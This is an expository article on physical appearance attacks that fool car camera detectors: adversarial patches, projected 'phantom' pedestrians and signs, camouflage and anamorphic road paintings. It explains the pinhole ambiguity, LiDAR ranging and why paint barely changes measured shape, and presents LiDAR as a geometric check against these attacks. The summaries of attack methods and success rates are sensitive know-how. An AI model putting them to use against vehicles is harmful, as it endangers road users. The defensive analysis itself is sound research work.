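# LiDAR Point Clouds as a Geometric Check on Manipulated Camera Images of Objects

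## How a change in appearance fools a camera

Automated cars and driver-assistance systems find the objects around them largely with cameras. A trained model, called the detector, marks the cars, pedestrians and traffic signs in each image. Researchers have shown that paint, printed patterns and projected light can make a detector mark a car where there is only road, miss a stop sign in plain view, or mislabel an object. Deliberately changing how a scene looks to cause such errors is called an appearance attack. Some vehicles also carry a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser light reflected from surfaces and returns a set of 3D positions, called a point cloud. Paint has colour but hardly any thickness, so the point cloud offers a separate way to check whether an object is the size that the detector's label implies.

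### From pixels to a named object

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write a detector's output as a set of triples, each with only a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. The box is a rectangle in the image, measured in pixels. The class comes from a list that the developers fixed before training.

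*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2018) describes how YOLO v2, a leading real-time detector of the time, produces such triples. The network divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes in each cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it computes a position and size, the probability that the box holds any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The program then multiplies the object probability by that of the most likely class and discards the box if the product is below a threshold, which Eykholt and colleagues set at 0.1. Finally, it removes boxes that largely duplicate one another.

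Suppose a box has an object probability of 0.8 and its most likely class, "car", has a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.72, which is above the threshold, so the detector keeps the box. If a pattern on the car lowers the object probability to 0.1, the product falls to 0.09, which is below the threshold, and the detector no longer reports the car, although a person could easily see it in the same picture.

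Each surviving box is a visual hypothesis that an object of a certain class occupies a certain part of the image. No value in the triple is in metres. The label "car" implies a body several metres long standing on the road, but an ordinary image detector does not check whether such a body is there.

### Why one image cannot fix size

Nor could it do so reliably from one picture. To a good approximation a camera works like a pinhole: light from the top and bottom of an object crosses at a single point and lands on the sensor. The triangle outside the camera and the triangle inside it have the same shape, which gives

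h = fH/Z

where h is the object's height in the image in pixels, f the focal length expressed in pixels, H the object's real height and Z its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high and 30 metres away is 50 pixels tall. So is a 15-centimetre model at 3 metres. The image fixes only the ratio H/Z, and every pair of height and distance with that ratio fits it equally well.

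*bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) recounts an extreme case of this ambiguity, in which a Tesla mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. The moon is about 3,500 kilometres across and about 384,000 kilometres away. A traffic-light lens 30 centimetres across covers the same angle at roughly 33 metres, an ordinary distance for a traffic light.

Experimenters use the same ambiguity. In its physical trials, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a camouflage meant to defeat vehicle detectors on a 1:18 scale model car. The test makes sense only if a detector would identify the model, which is about 25 centimetres long, as a car without the camouflage.

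A program can estimate an object's distance from a single image by assuming its height. If it knows that the object is a car, it can use 1.5 metres for H and solve for Z. But if it misclassifies the object or mistakes a toy for the real thing, it will get the distance wrong. It would place the model car at 30 metres instead of 3. The object's shadow and the point where it meets the road can also help, but these are patterns in the image too, and someone can imitate them with paint. Recovering depth from the shift between views takes more than one frame, from either a second camera or a moving one.

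### Creating, hiding and renaming

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, distinguish three aims of an attack: object fabrication, where the detector reports an object that does not exist; object vanishing, where it misses a real object; and miscategorization, where it finds the object but gives it the wrong class. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines the last more precisely, as changing only the labels while the boxes stay correct. *AdROD* (2026), which is about defending detectors, also counts an attack as successful when the object keeps its class but the box fits it badly.

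Much of this literature concerns digital attacks, in which the attacker edits the pixels. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these from physical attacks, in which the attacker has access to the scene but not to the sensor or its data. Appearance attacks are physical, and they are harder to carry out than digital ones because the pattern has to keep working under changes of light, distance and viewing angle.

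The simplest way to make a camera system detect an object that isn't there is to show it a picture of one. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems: the one in the Tesla Model X, and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver. When they projected the image of a pedestrian onto a road, the Tesla braked. A projected road sign caused the Mobileye to issue false notifications. On their project page, they define a phantom as a "depthless visual object" that such a system mistakes for a real one. They also report that a stop sign inserted for 125 milliseconds into an advertisement on a digital billboard made the Tesla stop. None of these attacks required access to the model or a specially computed pattern. They attribute the fault to the detectors not having been trained to distinguish real objects from pictures of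 them.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect a projection. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, repeated the billboard test with a stop sign shown for half a second on a 42-inch screen. They concluded that the car treated the phantom as real despite the disagreement between its camera and its depth sensors. On the project page, they guess that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, which is plausible, though they inferred it from the car's behaviour and not from its software. If they are right, a depth sensor gives no protection against phantoms unless the car's software treats its measurements as evidence against what the camera detects.

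The projected pedestrian is stronger evidence than the stop sign. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* reported that Tesla's stop-sign recognition was still experimental at the time, so the researchers left that demonstration out of their paper. They also said they had done nothing to influence the sudden braking for phantoms.

Printed images can fool a camera system, as projected ones can. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and colleagues fixed a printed lottery advertisement to the back of one car and followed it with another that carried a Mobileye 630 PRO. The unit read two numbers in the advertisement as speed limits in km/h. One was a 30, which the researchers had changed from 35, and the other was a 50, which was already in the original advertisement. In preparatory tests, the unit also recognised signs projected in the wrong colours and signs projected onto the leaves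 of a tree. Nassi and colleagues conclude that it identifies signs by their outline and ignores colour and surroundings.

Hiding an object usually takes more preparation. Eykholt and colleagues covered a real stop sign with a printed poster, or put stickers on it, and filmed it from up to 30 feet away. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, missed the sign in 40.2% of outdoor frames with the poster, even though the team had not tuned the poster for it. The team also reported early results with stickers that made a detector find stop signs where there were none.

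Such patterns, called adversarial patches, are printed designs optimised to make a detector err when they are in view. Any patch hides part of an object, which could by itself make the detector fail, so Zhu and colleagues also pasted plain grey patches into the same test images for comparison. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which measures how well the reported boxes and classes match the true ones, with 100 as a perfect score. Averaged over three detectors on a standard image collection, the score was 54.2 with the grey patch and 28.3 with the optimised one, so the pattern itself causes much of the damage. For printed patches in real scenes, the paper shows example detections but gives no success rate.

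Camouflage extends the patch over a whole vehicle. In the scale-model trials of *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, covering the car with printed film succeeded in about 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the type of detector. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a trial with camouflage projected onto 3D-printed scenes, in which the detector missed every vehicle. That trial used too few images for the usual accuracy measure to be reliable, so the result shows little more than that the method can work outside a computer.

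Hiding attacks have worked less often on real cars than on research models. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four commercial car models past doctored stop and speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park. Two of the 30 combinations of attack and car worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car model, and the other 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

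Memory seems to be part of the explanation. In three of the four cars, a sign that the system had detected for as little as one second stayed in memory until the car had driven past it, even when the researchers had removed the sign a minute earlier. An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to succeed at every moment when the camera could detect the sign during the approach, whereas an attack that creates a sign has to succeed only for a moment. Frame-by-frame success rates therefore tend to overstate the danger from hiding attacks and may well understate the danger from created objects.

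Renaming is the least documented effect outdoors. The clearest deliberate cases are digital. *TOG* (2020) shows a detector labelling a stop sign "umbrella" after changes to the image too small for a person to notice. Nassi and colleagues mention a Tesla on the road that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt, though this was not a deliberate attack. They also cite earlier work in which printed traffic signs with negligible changes misled a commercial system made by HARMAN. The boundary between renaming and creating is rather loose outdoors, because some surface always lies behind the box. One could describe the lottery number as a nonexistent sign or a mislabelled advertisement. The description makes little difference to a test that measures surfaces, because the test depends on the size and shape of whatever is there.

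### Road art that looks solid from one place

A figure projected onto asphalt is a crude illusion, and it needs darkness. In *PHANTOM* (December 2025), Shuvo and Hossain examined a subtler one based on anamorphic art, which street painters use to make a flat drawing look like a solid object from one chosen spot. It works because each pixel records the light arriving along one line of sight, but not how far away that light began. A patch of paint on the road can therefore fill the same pixel as a car's bumper that is nearer to the camera and well above the ground. If the paint reproduces every pixel correctly, the image is that of a car. From anywhere else the painting looks stretched, and according to Shuvo and Hossain people take it for ordinary road marking.

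They placed such markings in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and drove a simulated car towards them at 20 to 50 miles per hour, in sun, cloud and rain, at noon, in the evening and at night. The car's camera fed one of four detectors: YOLOv5, SSD, Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet. Shuvo and Hossain had designed the markings to fool an older model, YOLOv2, without using any of these four. They divided the approach into one-metre steps and took 25 measurements in each. They counted a frame as a success if the detector classified the marking as a real object with a confidence above 80%.

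Shuvo and Hossain report a success rate above 90% under the best conditions and 60% to 80% in poorer ones. The illusion began to work within 6 to 10 metres of the marking. They estimate that this left 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to react at 30 to 40 miles per hour, while a safe manoeuvre needs at least 1.5 seconds.

The headline figure describes the best stretch of the approach. Shuvo and Hossain also computed how much of the maximum possible success the attack achieved over the whole range from 3 to 9 metres, and here the results are more modest:

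| Detector | Share of maximum success, 3–9 m |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 |
| SSD | 0.54 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.52 |
| RetinaNet | 0.27 |

Rain lowered the best of these figures from 0.71 to 0.56. Shuvo and Hossain attribute RetinaNet's low figure to its weaker accuracy on ordinary objects rather than to any resistance. They may be right, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

A map of the image regions that most influenced YOLOv5 highlighted the wheels and rear edge of the painted car. The numerical features that the network computed from the painted car correlated at about 0.97 with those from an ordinary car image. By the time the detector assigns a class, its data therefore contains very little that could distinguish the two.

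Shuvo and Hossain ran all of these tests in simulation, and there is reason to expect lower figures outdoors. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* also developed its camouflage in CARLA and reports that it did worse in physical trials, mainly because of differences between the simulated scenes and the real ones. Asphalt is rough, paint wears, and a car that drifts sideways leaves the spot from which the picture looks right. The geometry of the illusion is sound, since street painters rely on it, but how often it would deceive a production car is unknown.

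### What the attacks leave alone

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists several dozen physical attacks by the form they take. Most are patches, stickers, printed images, patterned clothing or light. The exceptions include a 3D-printed object and attacks that use sound or tamper with the camera, which fall outside the definition of an appearance attack.

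The rest change the colour and brightness that reach the lens but leave the shape of the scene as it was. A sticker adds a fraction of a millimetre to a stop sign. Camouflage film follows the body of the car beneath it, and a projected pedestrian adds nothing to the road. A billboard with a picture of a car is still a flat panel. In *Ghost Attack*, a study of face recognition, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) call the weakness behind the projected phantoms a "depth-collapsed" sensing flaw. The term also fits the printed and painted cases. The attacker changes the one kind of information that a camera records and doesn't have to build anything the size of a car.

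A LiDAR can measure the surfaces within the detector's bounding box, whatever their colour, and so supply the dimensions that the image does not determine. If those dimensions are impossible for the class the detector assigned, the vehicle's software has reason to reject that classification.

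## How laser ranging builds a point cloud

A laser pulse takes about 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to travel to a car 30 metres away and back, but only 20 for a model car 3 metres away that looks the same to a camera. A LiDAR measures these delays in hundreds of thousands of directions per scan, and software converts each delay into the position of a point on a surface.

### Timing one pulse

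A pulse that reflects from a surface at distance r travels 2r in total. If it returns after a time t, and c is the speed of light, then 2r = ct, which gives

r = ct/2

*Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) also divides the range by the refractive index of the air, a correction of only about 0.03%, or 1.5 centimetres at 50 metres. Timing matters far more. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the pulse has to go out and back, so a timing error of 1 nanosecond moves the point by about 15 centimetres. To place the point within 3 centimetres, the electronics have to time the echo to within 0.2 nanoseconds.

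The pulse lasts much longer than that. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) models a sensor with a 6-nanosecond pulse, which is 1.8 metres long. The sensor can still achieve centimetre precision because it times a single feature of the echo, usually the moment when the detector's signal rises past a set voltage.

Most automotive sensors use infrared light with a wavelength of about 905 nanometres, because cheap silicon detectors respond to it. Light at 1,550 nanometres is safer for the eye, so the laser can be more powerful, but the detectors cost more. In Guo's model the pulse peaks at 45 watts. The surface it hits scatters the light in all directions, and a lens 5 centimetres across collects a tiny part of it. Guo's figures imply an echo of about 0.2 microwatts from a surface 100 metres away that reflects 10% of the light. The echo weakens with the square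 of the distance, so at 200 metres it has a quarter of that power.

The sensor needs a detector that can amplify such a faint signal. An avalanche photodiode multiplies the current that the light produces by about 100. A single-photon avalanche diode, or SPAD, multiplies it by about a million, so a single photon can trigger it. A SPAD then needs a few nanoseconds to recover, so makers build SPADs in arrays, where some cells are ready while others recover. TechInsights' *Robosense EM4 Long-Range Digital LiDAR Device Essentials Folder* (2026) identifies a SPAD chip of about 200,000 pixels in the EM4, a sensor from the Chinese company RoboSense.

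Sunlight reaches the detector too, and its random fluctuations can look like an echo. A high threshold voltage excludes most of these fluctuations but also excludes faint echoes from distant objects. Guo sets the threshold at five times the standard deviation of the noise and defines the maximum range as the distance at which the sensor still detects half of the echoes. The receiver in this model compares the signal with the threshold 400 times after each pulse. With these settings, sunlight causes a false return for roughly one pulse in 8,000, so a scan of 350,000 pulses could contain about 40 points where there is no surface. An isolated point is therefore weak evidence of an object, but 40 neighbouring points at nearly the same distance are very unlikely to be noise.

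### Frequency-modulated LiDAR

Some sensors do not time a pulse at all. A frequency-modulated continuous-wave LiDAR, or FMCW LiDAR, shines without interruption while the frequency of its light rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing light has moved to a higher frequency. The sensor mixes the two and measures the difference between them, Δf. If the frequency rises at a rate γ, the delay is

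t = Δf/γ

and the range follows from r = ct/2 as before. Suppose the frequency rises by 1 gigahertz in 10 microseconds. A stationary surface at 50 metres returns the light after 334 nanoseconds, and the difference is 33.4 megahertz.

A moving surface also shifts the frequency of the light through the Doppler effect. To separate the effects of distance and speed, the sensor sweeps the frequency up and then down. For a car approaching at 10 metres per second and light with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, the Doppler shift is 12.9 megahertz. The sensor measures a difference between the outgoing and returning light of 20.5 megahertz on the upward sweep and 46.3 on the downward one. Their average, 33.4, gives the range, and half the gap between them, 12.9, gives the speed.

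An FMCW LiDAR directly measures speed along the line of sight, whereas a pulsed LiDAR has to estimate speed from several successive scans. The direct measurement can help software separate the points on a moving car from those on the wall behind it. Sunlight and the lasers of other vehicles also interfere less with an FMCW sensor, because their light does not match its own. But FMCW needs a high-quality laser whose light stays regular over the whole path out and back. Guo describes pulse timing as the most popular method, and both the EM4 and Hesai's OT128, the other long-range sensor described in detail below, use it.

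### From one range to a whole scan

One pulse gives the distance in one direction. A single laser would take too long to cover a whole scene, because light takes 1.5 microseconds to reach an object 230 metres away and return. A laser that waits for each echo can make at most about 650,000 measurements a second. The OT128, which the Chinese company Hesai sells for driverless trucks and robotaxis, makes 3,456,000, according to the company's *Revolutionizing Robotrucking with Precision Lidar Solutions*. It splits these measurements among 128 channels that point at different vertical angles. The whole assembly rotates, usually ten times a second, to cover the full circle around the vehicle.

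Rotating units are bulky, and vibration can damage them. The OT128 contradicts Guo's description of them as mainly a component of robot vacuum cleaners. A design with fixed lasers and a moving mirror is easier to build into consumer cars. RoboSense's *EM4 User Manual* (2025) describes 13 vertically stacked blocks of lasers, each lighting the scene for 40 rows of detectors, for a total of 520 rows. A rotating mirror sweeps the beams across a 120° field, and the sensor takes readings in 1,200 columns. Ten scans a second produce 6.24 million points.

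Other designs use a tiny tilting mirror on a chip or do not scan at all. A flash LiDAR lights the whole scene at once and times the reflections on a grid of detectors, like a camera sensor. It has no moving parts, but its range is short because it spreads its laser power over the whole scene.

A reading at this stage consists of a range r, a horizontal angle θ and a vertical angle φ. RoboSense's manual measures x forwards, y to the left and z upwards from the sensor. The range has a horizontal part, r cos φ, which divides into a forward and a sideways distance, and a vertical part:

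x = r cos φ cos θ

y = r cos φ sin θ

z = r sin φ

For a return at 50 metres, 2° to the left and 1° below the horizontal, the formulas give x = 49.96, y = 1.74 and z = −0.87, which places the surface almost 50 metres ahead of the sensor, 1.74 metres to its left and 87 centimetres below it. The software repeats this calculation for every return and stores a brightness value with each position. The result is the point cloud, with all coordinates in metres.

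Angle errors matter as well as range errors. If θ is wrong by 0.1°, a point at 50 metres moves sideways by 9 centimetres. Hesai (2023) therefore supplies every OT128 with a file of its channels' exact angles. The beam also widens as it travels, typically by about a thousandth of the distance, so at 50 metres the spot is about 5 centimetres across. At the edge of a car, part of the spot can fall on the bodywork and the rest on a wall behind, producing two echoes. The EM4 can report both, or only the nearest, the strongest or the last.

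The sensor measures directions one after another, so a scan records different parts of the scene at different times. At a relative speed of 20 metres per second, a car moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second. This motion affects the car's measured shape much less than its measured position, because the beam crosses the car quickly. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 2° of the view at a distance of 50 metres. The beam of a sensor that sweeps 120° in at most a tenth of a second crosses those 2° in less than 2 milliseconds, and the car moves about 3 centimetres in that time.

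At ten scans a second, the laser also passes over the billboard at least once during the briefest phantom described earlier, the stop sign that appeared for 125 milliseconds. That scan measures the same flat panel as the scans before and after it.

### How many points land on an object

A LiDAR sends its pulses at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. The gap in metres is the distance multiplied by the angle in radians, where 1° is 0.01745 radians. Take a sensor with 0.2° between columns and 0.4° between rows. At 50 metres its points are 17.5 centimetres apart horizontally and 35 centimetres apart vertically. The rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high then gets

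1.8/0.175 ≈ 10 columns and 1.5/0.35 ≈ 4 rows

or about 40 points. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall gets about 3 columns and 5 rows.

For an object of width W and height H, with angular gaps Δθ and Δφ in radians, the number of points is roughly

N ≈ WH/(r² Δθ Δφ)

The formula contains r² because both gaps grow in proportion to distance. At twice the distance, half as many columns and half as many rows land on the object, so it gets a quarter of the points. The table gives the results for this spacing and for the finer spacing of the EM4. The results assume the object faces the sensor, nothing hides it, and every pulse produces a return.

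| Distance | Car, 0.2° × 0.4° | Pedestrian, 0.2° × 0.4° | Car, 0.1° × 0.05° | Pedestrian, 0.1° × 0.05° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 177 | 56 | 2,840 | 890 |
| 50 m | 44 | 14 | 709 | 223 |
| 100 m | 11 | 3 or 4 | 177 | 56 |
| 200 m | 3 | 1 | 44 | 14 |

The formula gives 44 points for the car at 50 metres, while multiplying whole columns by whole rows gives 40, because the formula keeps the fractions. The actual count depends on where the grid falls on the car. The car may get four rows or five, which span 1.05 or 1.40 metres from lowest to highest, both less than its actual height of 1.5 metres. The finer sensor's rows are less than 5 centimetres apart at the same distance, so the gap between the measured and actual height is much smaller.

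The finer sensor fires 16 times as many pulses into the same area, so it places as many points on an object at 200 metres as the coarser one does at 50. Echoes weaken with distance, and dark surfaces reflect less light than pale ones, so some of these points will be missing at long range.

The number of points alone isn't enough to determine an object's size. The model car at 3 metres takes up the same angles as the real car at 30 metres, so it gets the same number of points. The points on the real car are farther apart in metres, but the software can calculate that spacing only because it has the range.

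Makers do not always space the rows evenly. On the OT128, rows near the horizontal are 0.125° apart, and those further up and down are about 0.36° apart. If the sensor is on a roof 2 metres above the road, a car 50 metres away lies entirely within the finely spaced rows and gets about 14 of them, compared with 4 at the coarser spacing. The coarser spacing mostly affects the nearby road, where objects are close enough to get plenty of points.

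### What current sensors measure

The next table compares three current sensors. The figures for the EM4-F come from RoboSense's manual, which covers that version of the EM4. Those for the smaller EMX come from RoboSense's product page and its store entry, *EMX*. The OT128's range and spacing come from Hesai's current product page, and its error and scan rate come from Hesai's 2023 manual. The last column applies the formula above to the rear of the car.

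| Sensor | Range error | Finest spacing (horizontal × vertical) | Range for a surface reflecting 10% | Scans per second | Points on the car at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM4-F | ±5 cm (one standard deviation) | 0.1° × 0.05° | at least 250 m | 10 | 710 |
| EMX | ±5 cm (typical) | 0.08° × 0.1° | 200 m | up to 20 | 440 |
| OT128 | ±3 cm (typical) | 0.1° × 0.125° | 200 m | 10 or 20 | 280 |

A sensor cannot always reach all of its best listed values at once. The EMX has 192 rows, and points spaced 0.08° apart across a 120° view form 1,500 columns. At ten scans a second, that makes 2.88 million points a second, exactly the maximum RoboSense advertises. At 20 scans a second, the sensor would have to space its points more widely or cover a narrower view. Hesai likewise lists the OT128's finest spacing only at ten scans a second.

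Advertised ranges also need careful reading. RoboSense's product page lists a range of up to 300 metres for the EMX, while the store entry lists 200 metres for a surface that reflects 10% of the light. The 200-metre figure is more useful for a dark car.

If the EM4-F's errors follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 5 centimetres means that about a third of its readings are off by more than that. The flat back of a van would appear as a layer of points roughly 20 centimetres thick. Averaging 40 points reduces the random error in the surface's measured distance to less than 1 centimetre, provided that the errors are independent. Averaging does not remove an error that affects every point equally, such as a fault in the clock.

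A single figure also does not show how the error varies with distance. For an older model, the OS1, the American maker Ouster lists a standard deviation of 1 centimetre up to 20 metres, 2 centimetres up to 50 and 5 centimetres beyond that. RoboSense measured its figure on a surface that reflects 90% of the light, while Ouster used one that reflects 10%, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even the largest of these errors is small next to the length of a car. At long distances, the gaps between points limit measurements of width or height more than the noise does.

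In May, Ouster (2026) announced the OS1 Max, a LiDAR sensor with 256 rows over 45° that records a colour for every point, so that a system can interpret road signs and brake lights using a single sensor. Paint can change those colours just as it changes a camera image, so a check on size would have to use only the ranges.

### Which vehicles carry LiDAR

Robotaxi companies disagree about whether they need LiDAR. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, fits its robotaxis with LiDAR, radar and cameras. The Chinese company WeRide also combines LiDAR with cameras, and Hesai says the LiDAR is the OT128. Tesla relies on cameras alone. In *Waymo Co-CEO Challenges Tesla's Camera-Only Robotaxi Approach*, Prior (2026) reported in August that Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov had contrasted Tesla's approach with Waymo's.

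Consumer cars with LiDAR are most common in China. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the HesaiTech Li Auto X01 LiDAR AT-128 Automotive* examines the Hesai sensor in Li Auto's cars. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), RoboSense has mass-produced versions of the EM4 with over 500 rows since July 2025 for flagship models from Zeekr and IM Motors. RoboticsTomorrow's *RoboSense EM Digital Platform Achieves Mass Production Across Entire Product Line* (2025) also lists Geely as a customer. Size is less of an obstacle than it was. The sensor described in Hesai's *ATX* weighs 360 grams and fits behind a windscreen or inside a headlight.

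These sensors face forwards and cover 120° to 140°, so a car with only one cannot measure objects beside or behind it. Vehicles that need a complete view use a rotating sensor or several fixed ones. KargoBot's driverless trucks, which carry coal and metals, use five Hesai AT128 sensors to cover all 360°.

Li and Ibanez-Guzman, who worked at the car maker Renault, judge that cameras recognise objects well but estimate distance poorly, and that LiDAR does the reverse, which is the technical case for carrying both sensors. Hesai's *Navigate with Confidence* adds that LiDAR supplies its own light, so it works at night, in tunnels and when facing the sun. Hesai sells LiDAR and so has an interest in the argument, but the physics supports it.

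Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reported that Waymo calls the idea of gradually improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit". The title of TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems* is blunter. The article's writer agrees after trying several robotaxis, but a few rides cannot settle a question about rare failures.

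Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long rejected LiDAR. He argues that people drive with their eyes, so a car with good enough vision software does not need an expensive extra sensor. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) presents his view alongside Waymo's reply, which wished him luck without it. Cost is still a factor, since RoboSense's store charges $2,999 for a single EMX, though car makers that order in bulk presumably pay much less.

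In August 2025 Musk raised a different objection, that LiDAR and radar reduce safety because the software has to decide which sensor to believe when they disagree with the cameras. This is a real difficulty, since the Tesla described earlier braked for a projected pedestrian even though it had radar. But a disagreement is hard to resolve only if both sensors are equally reliable on the disputed point, and LiDAR is far more reliable than a single camera image for measuring the distance to a surface.

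## Why paint hardly changes the measured shape

A coat of paint a tenth of a millimetre thick moves the measured surface that much closer to the sensor and shortens the light's round trip by less than a trillionth of a second. This shift is several hundred times smaller than the 3 to 5 centimetres of error in current sensors. Paint has a much larger effect on how much light returns. If too little returns, the sensor records no point. The strength of the returning light also slightly affects when the electronics register it.

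### How much light comes back

For a matt surface large enough to catch the whole beam, *A Review of LIDAR Radiometric Processing* gives the received power as

P = P₀ D² η ρ cos α / (4r²)

Here P₀ is the power of the outgoing pulse, D the diameter of the lens, and η the fraction of light that survives the air and the sensor's own optics. The reflectance ρ is the share of the laser light that the surface sends back instead of absorbing. The angle of incidence α lies between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r is the distance. For one sensor in steady conditions, P₀, D and η stay roughly constant, which leaves

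P ∝ ρ cos α / r²

The r² appears because the scattered light spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance. The cosine appears because a matt surface sends less light back along the beam when it is tilted. At 60° it sends back half as much as when it faces the sensor, and at 80° about a sixth as much. Paint changes ρ, which does not appear in the formula for range, r = ct/2.

Returned power falls faster with distance if the object is too small to fill the beam. *Dual-Wavelength LiDAR with a Single-Pixel Detector Based on the Time-Stretched Method* starts from the general radar equation, in which power falls as r⁴ instead of r² because the light spreads out on the way to the object and on the way back. A surface that fills the beam avoids the first loss, since no light misses it. Muckenhuber, Holzer and Bockaj (2020), in *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material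 Properties and Lidar Capabilities*, add the case of an object narrower than the beam in only one dimension, such as a wire, where power falls as r³. At 50 metres the beam is about 5 centimetres across, so the r² relation holds for nearly all of a car's bodywork.

The relation also fails very close to the sensor. *Off-Road LiDAR Intensity Based Semantic Segmentation* (2024) plots the brightness of grass against its distance and applies the r² correction only beyond 6 metres. Some scanners are also designed to reduce the brightness values of nearby objects. The brightness value stored with a point is therefore only a rough measure of reflectance, even after correction for distance and angle.

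### Dark surfaces lose their distant points

Setting P equal to the smallest power that the sensor can detect and solving for distance gives the maximum range:

r_max ∝ √(ρ cos α)

Cutting a surface's reflectance from 80% to 5% divides the returning light by 16 and the maximum range by √16, or 4. The table applies this square-root relationship to a sensor that can detect a surface of 10% reflectance at 200 metres, the range that RoboSense lists for the EMX and Hesai lists for the OT128. The table ignores light lost in the air.

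| Reflectance at the laser's wavelength | Maximum range, facing the sensor | Maximum range, tilted by 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 566 m | 400 m |
| 40% | 400 m | 283 m |
| 10% | 200 m | 141 m |
| 5% | 141 m | 100 m |
| 2% | 89 m | 63 m |
| 1% | 63 m | 45 m |

Haze shortens the longest ranges most, because the light has more air to cross, so the real difference in range between pale and dark surfaces is somewhat smaller. The limits are also less sharp than in the table. Muckenhuber and colleagues use a single cut-off in their model but point out that the chance of detection declines over a wide range of distances. A dark car driving away would therefore lose its points gradually.

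At 50 metres, a surface with 5% reflectance facing this sensor returns eight times the minimum detectable power. Repainting a car from white to black would therefore remove hardly any points at that distance and leave the rest where they were. At 130 metres, the same surface returns barely more than the minimum, and panels that slope away from the sensor return too little to detect, so the car would seem smaller than it is.

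Ordinary paint can therefore make an object appear smaller in a LiDAR point cloud, or hide it at a distance, but it cannot add points where there is no surface. All the returns from a pedestrian painted on asphalt lie at the height of the road, however realistic the painting looks.

In *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2023) compared a black car with a white one of the same model. Each car drove away from the sensor at 20 kilometres per hour, from 0 to 100 metres, on a straight road in Nevada. The sensor recorded almost the same number of points from both cars at every distance, although the white car's returns were brighter. The paper's text gives the difference in brightness as 10% for distances up to 80 metres, but its summary table lists a drop of 33.2%.

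The range relation predicts this result for black paint that reflects 5% or more, and the test did not reach the distances where a difference should appear. It also took place at night, when conditions are easier. In a separate comparison, Park and colleagues recorded fewer points from the white car by day than by night at distances of 10 to 50 metres.

Rain can make the difference in point count between light and dark cars much larger. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows two cars side by side on a rainy day, a white one with a normal number of points and a black one with almost none. The paper attributes this to the black car's reflection falling below the sensor's threshold.

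Wet paint may be part of the reason. The radiometric review cites measurements showing that moisture lowered the reflectance of brick by 30% to 50%. But halving the reflectance shortens the maximum range by only 29%, so this effect would hide a car only if its returns were already weak. Rain in the air also weakens the beam, and a film of water on glossy paint can reflect light away from the sensor. The example shows that a real car can almost vanish, but not how often this happens.

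Researchers who test 3D detectors imitate such losses by deleting points. *Robo3D* (2023) removes a set percentage of the points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles, and the 2022 benchmark deletes each point on an object with a probability of one half. Random deletion probably distorts a size measurement less than a real dark surface does. If half of 40 evenly spread points disappear at random, the remaining 20 usually reach close to the car's edges. But the measured length or height shrinks if all the points on the sloping panels disappear.

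### Colour is a poor guide to infrared reflectance

People see light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres, and the same paint can reflect a quite different share of the infrared light a LiDAR uses, at 905 or 1,550 nanometres. *A Smartphone Integrated Hand-Held Gap and Flush Measurement System*, a paper on checking the fit of car body panels, reports that white-painted metal reflects around 80% of visible light and black-painted metal around 10%, but these percentages may be different for infrared light.

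How much infrared light a black paint reflects depends on its pigment. Carbon black, a common one, absorbs infrared as well as visible light, but other black pigments reflect much of the infrared. Leaves, similarly, look dark green but are bright at 905 nanometres. Results can also differ between lasers at 905 and 1,550 nanometres, because water absorbs far more light at the longer wavelength. A wet surface may therefore lose more of its points in a 1,550-nanometre scan.

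*Cyclops* (2026) generates colour images from LiDAR data, but materials with nearly the same infrared reflectance can have different colours. In these cases, the system tends to choose the colour that was most common for that reflectance in its training data, so the images look plausible but can have the wrong colours.

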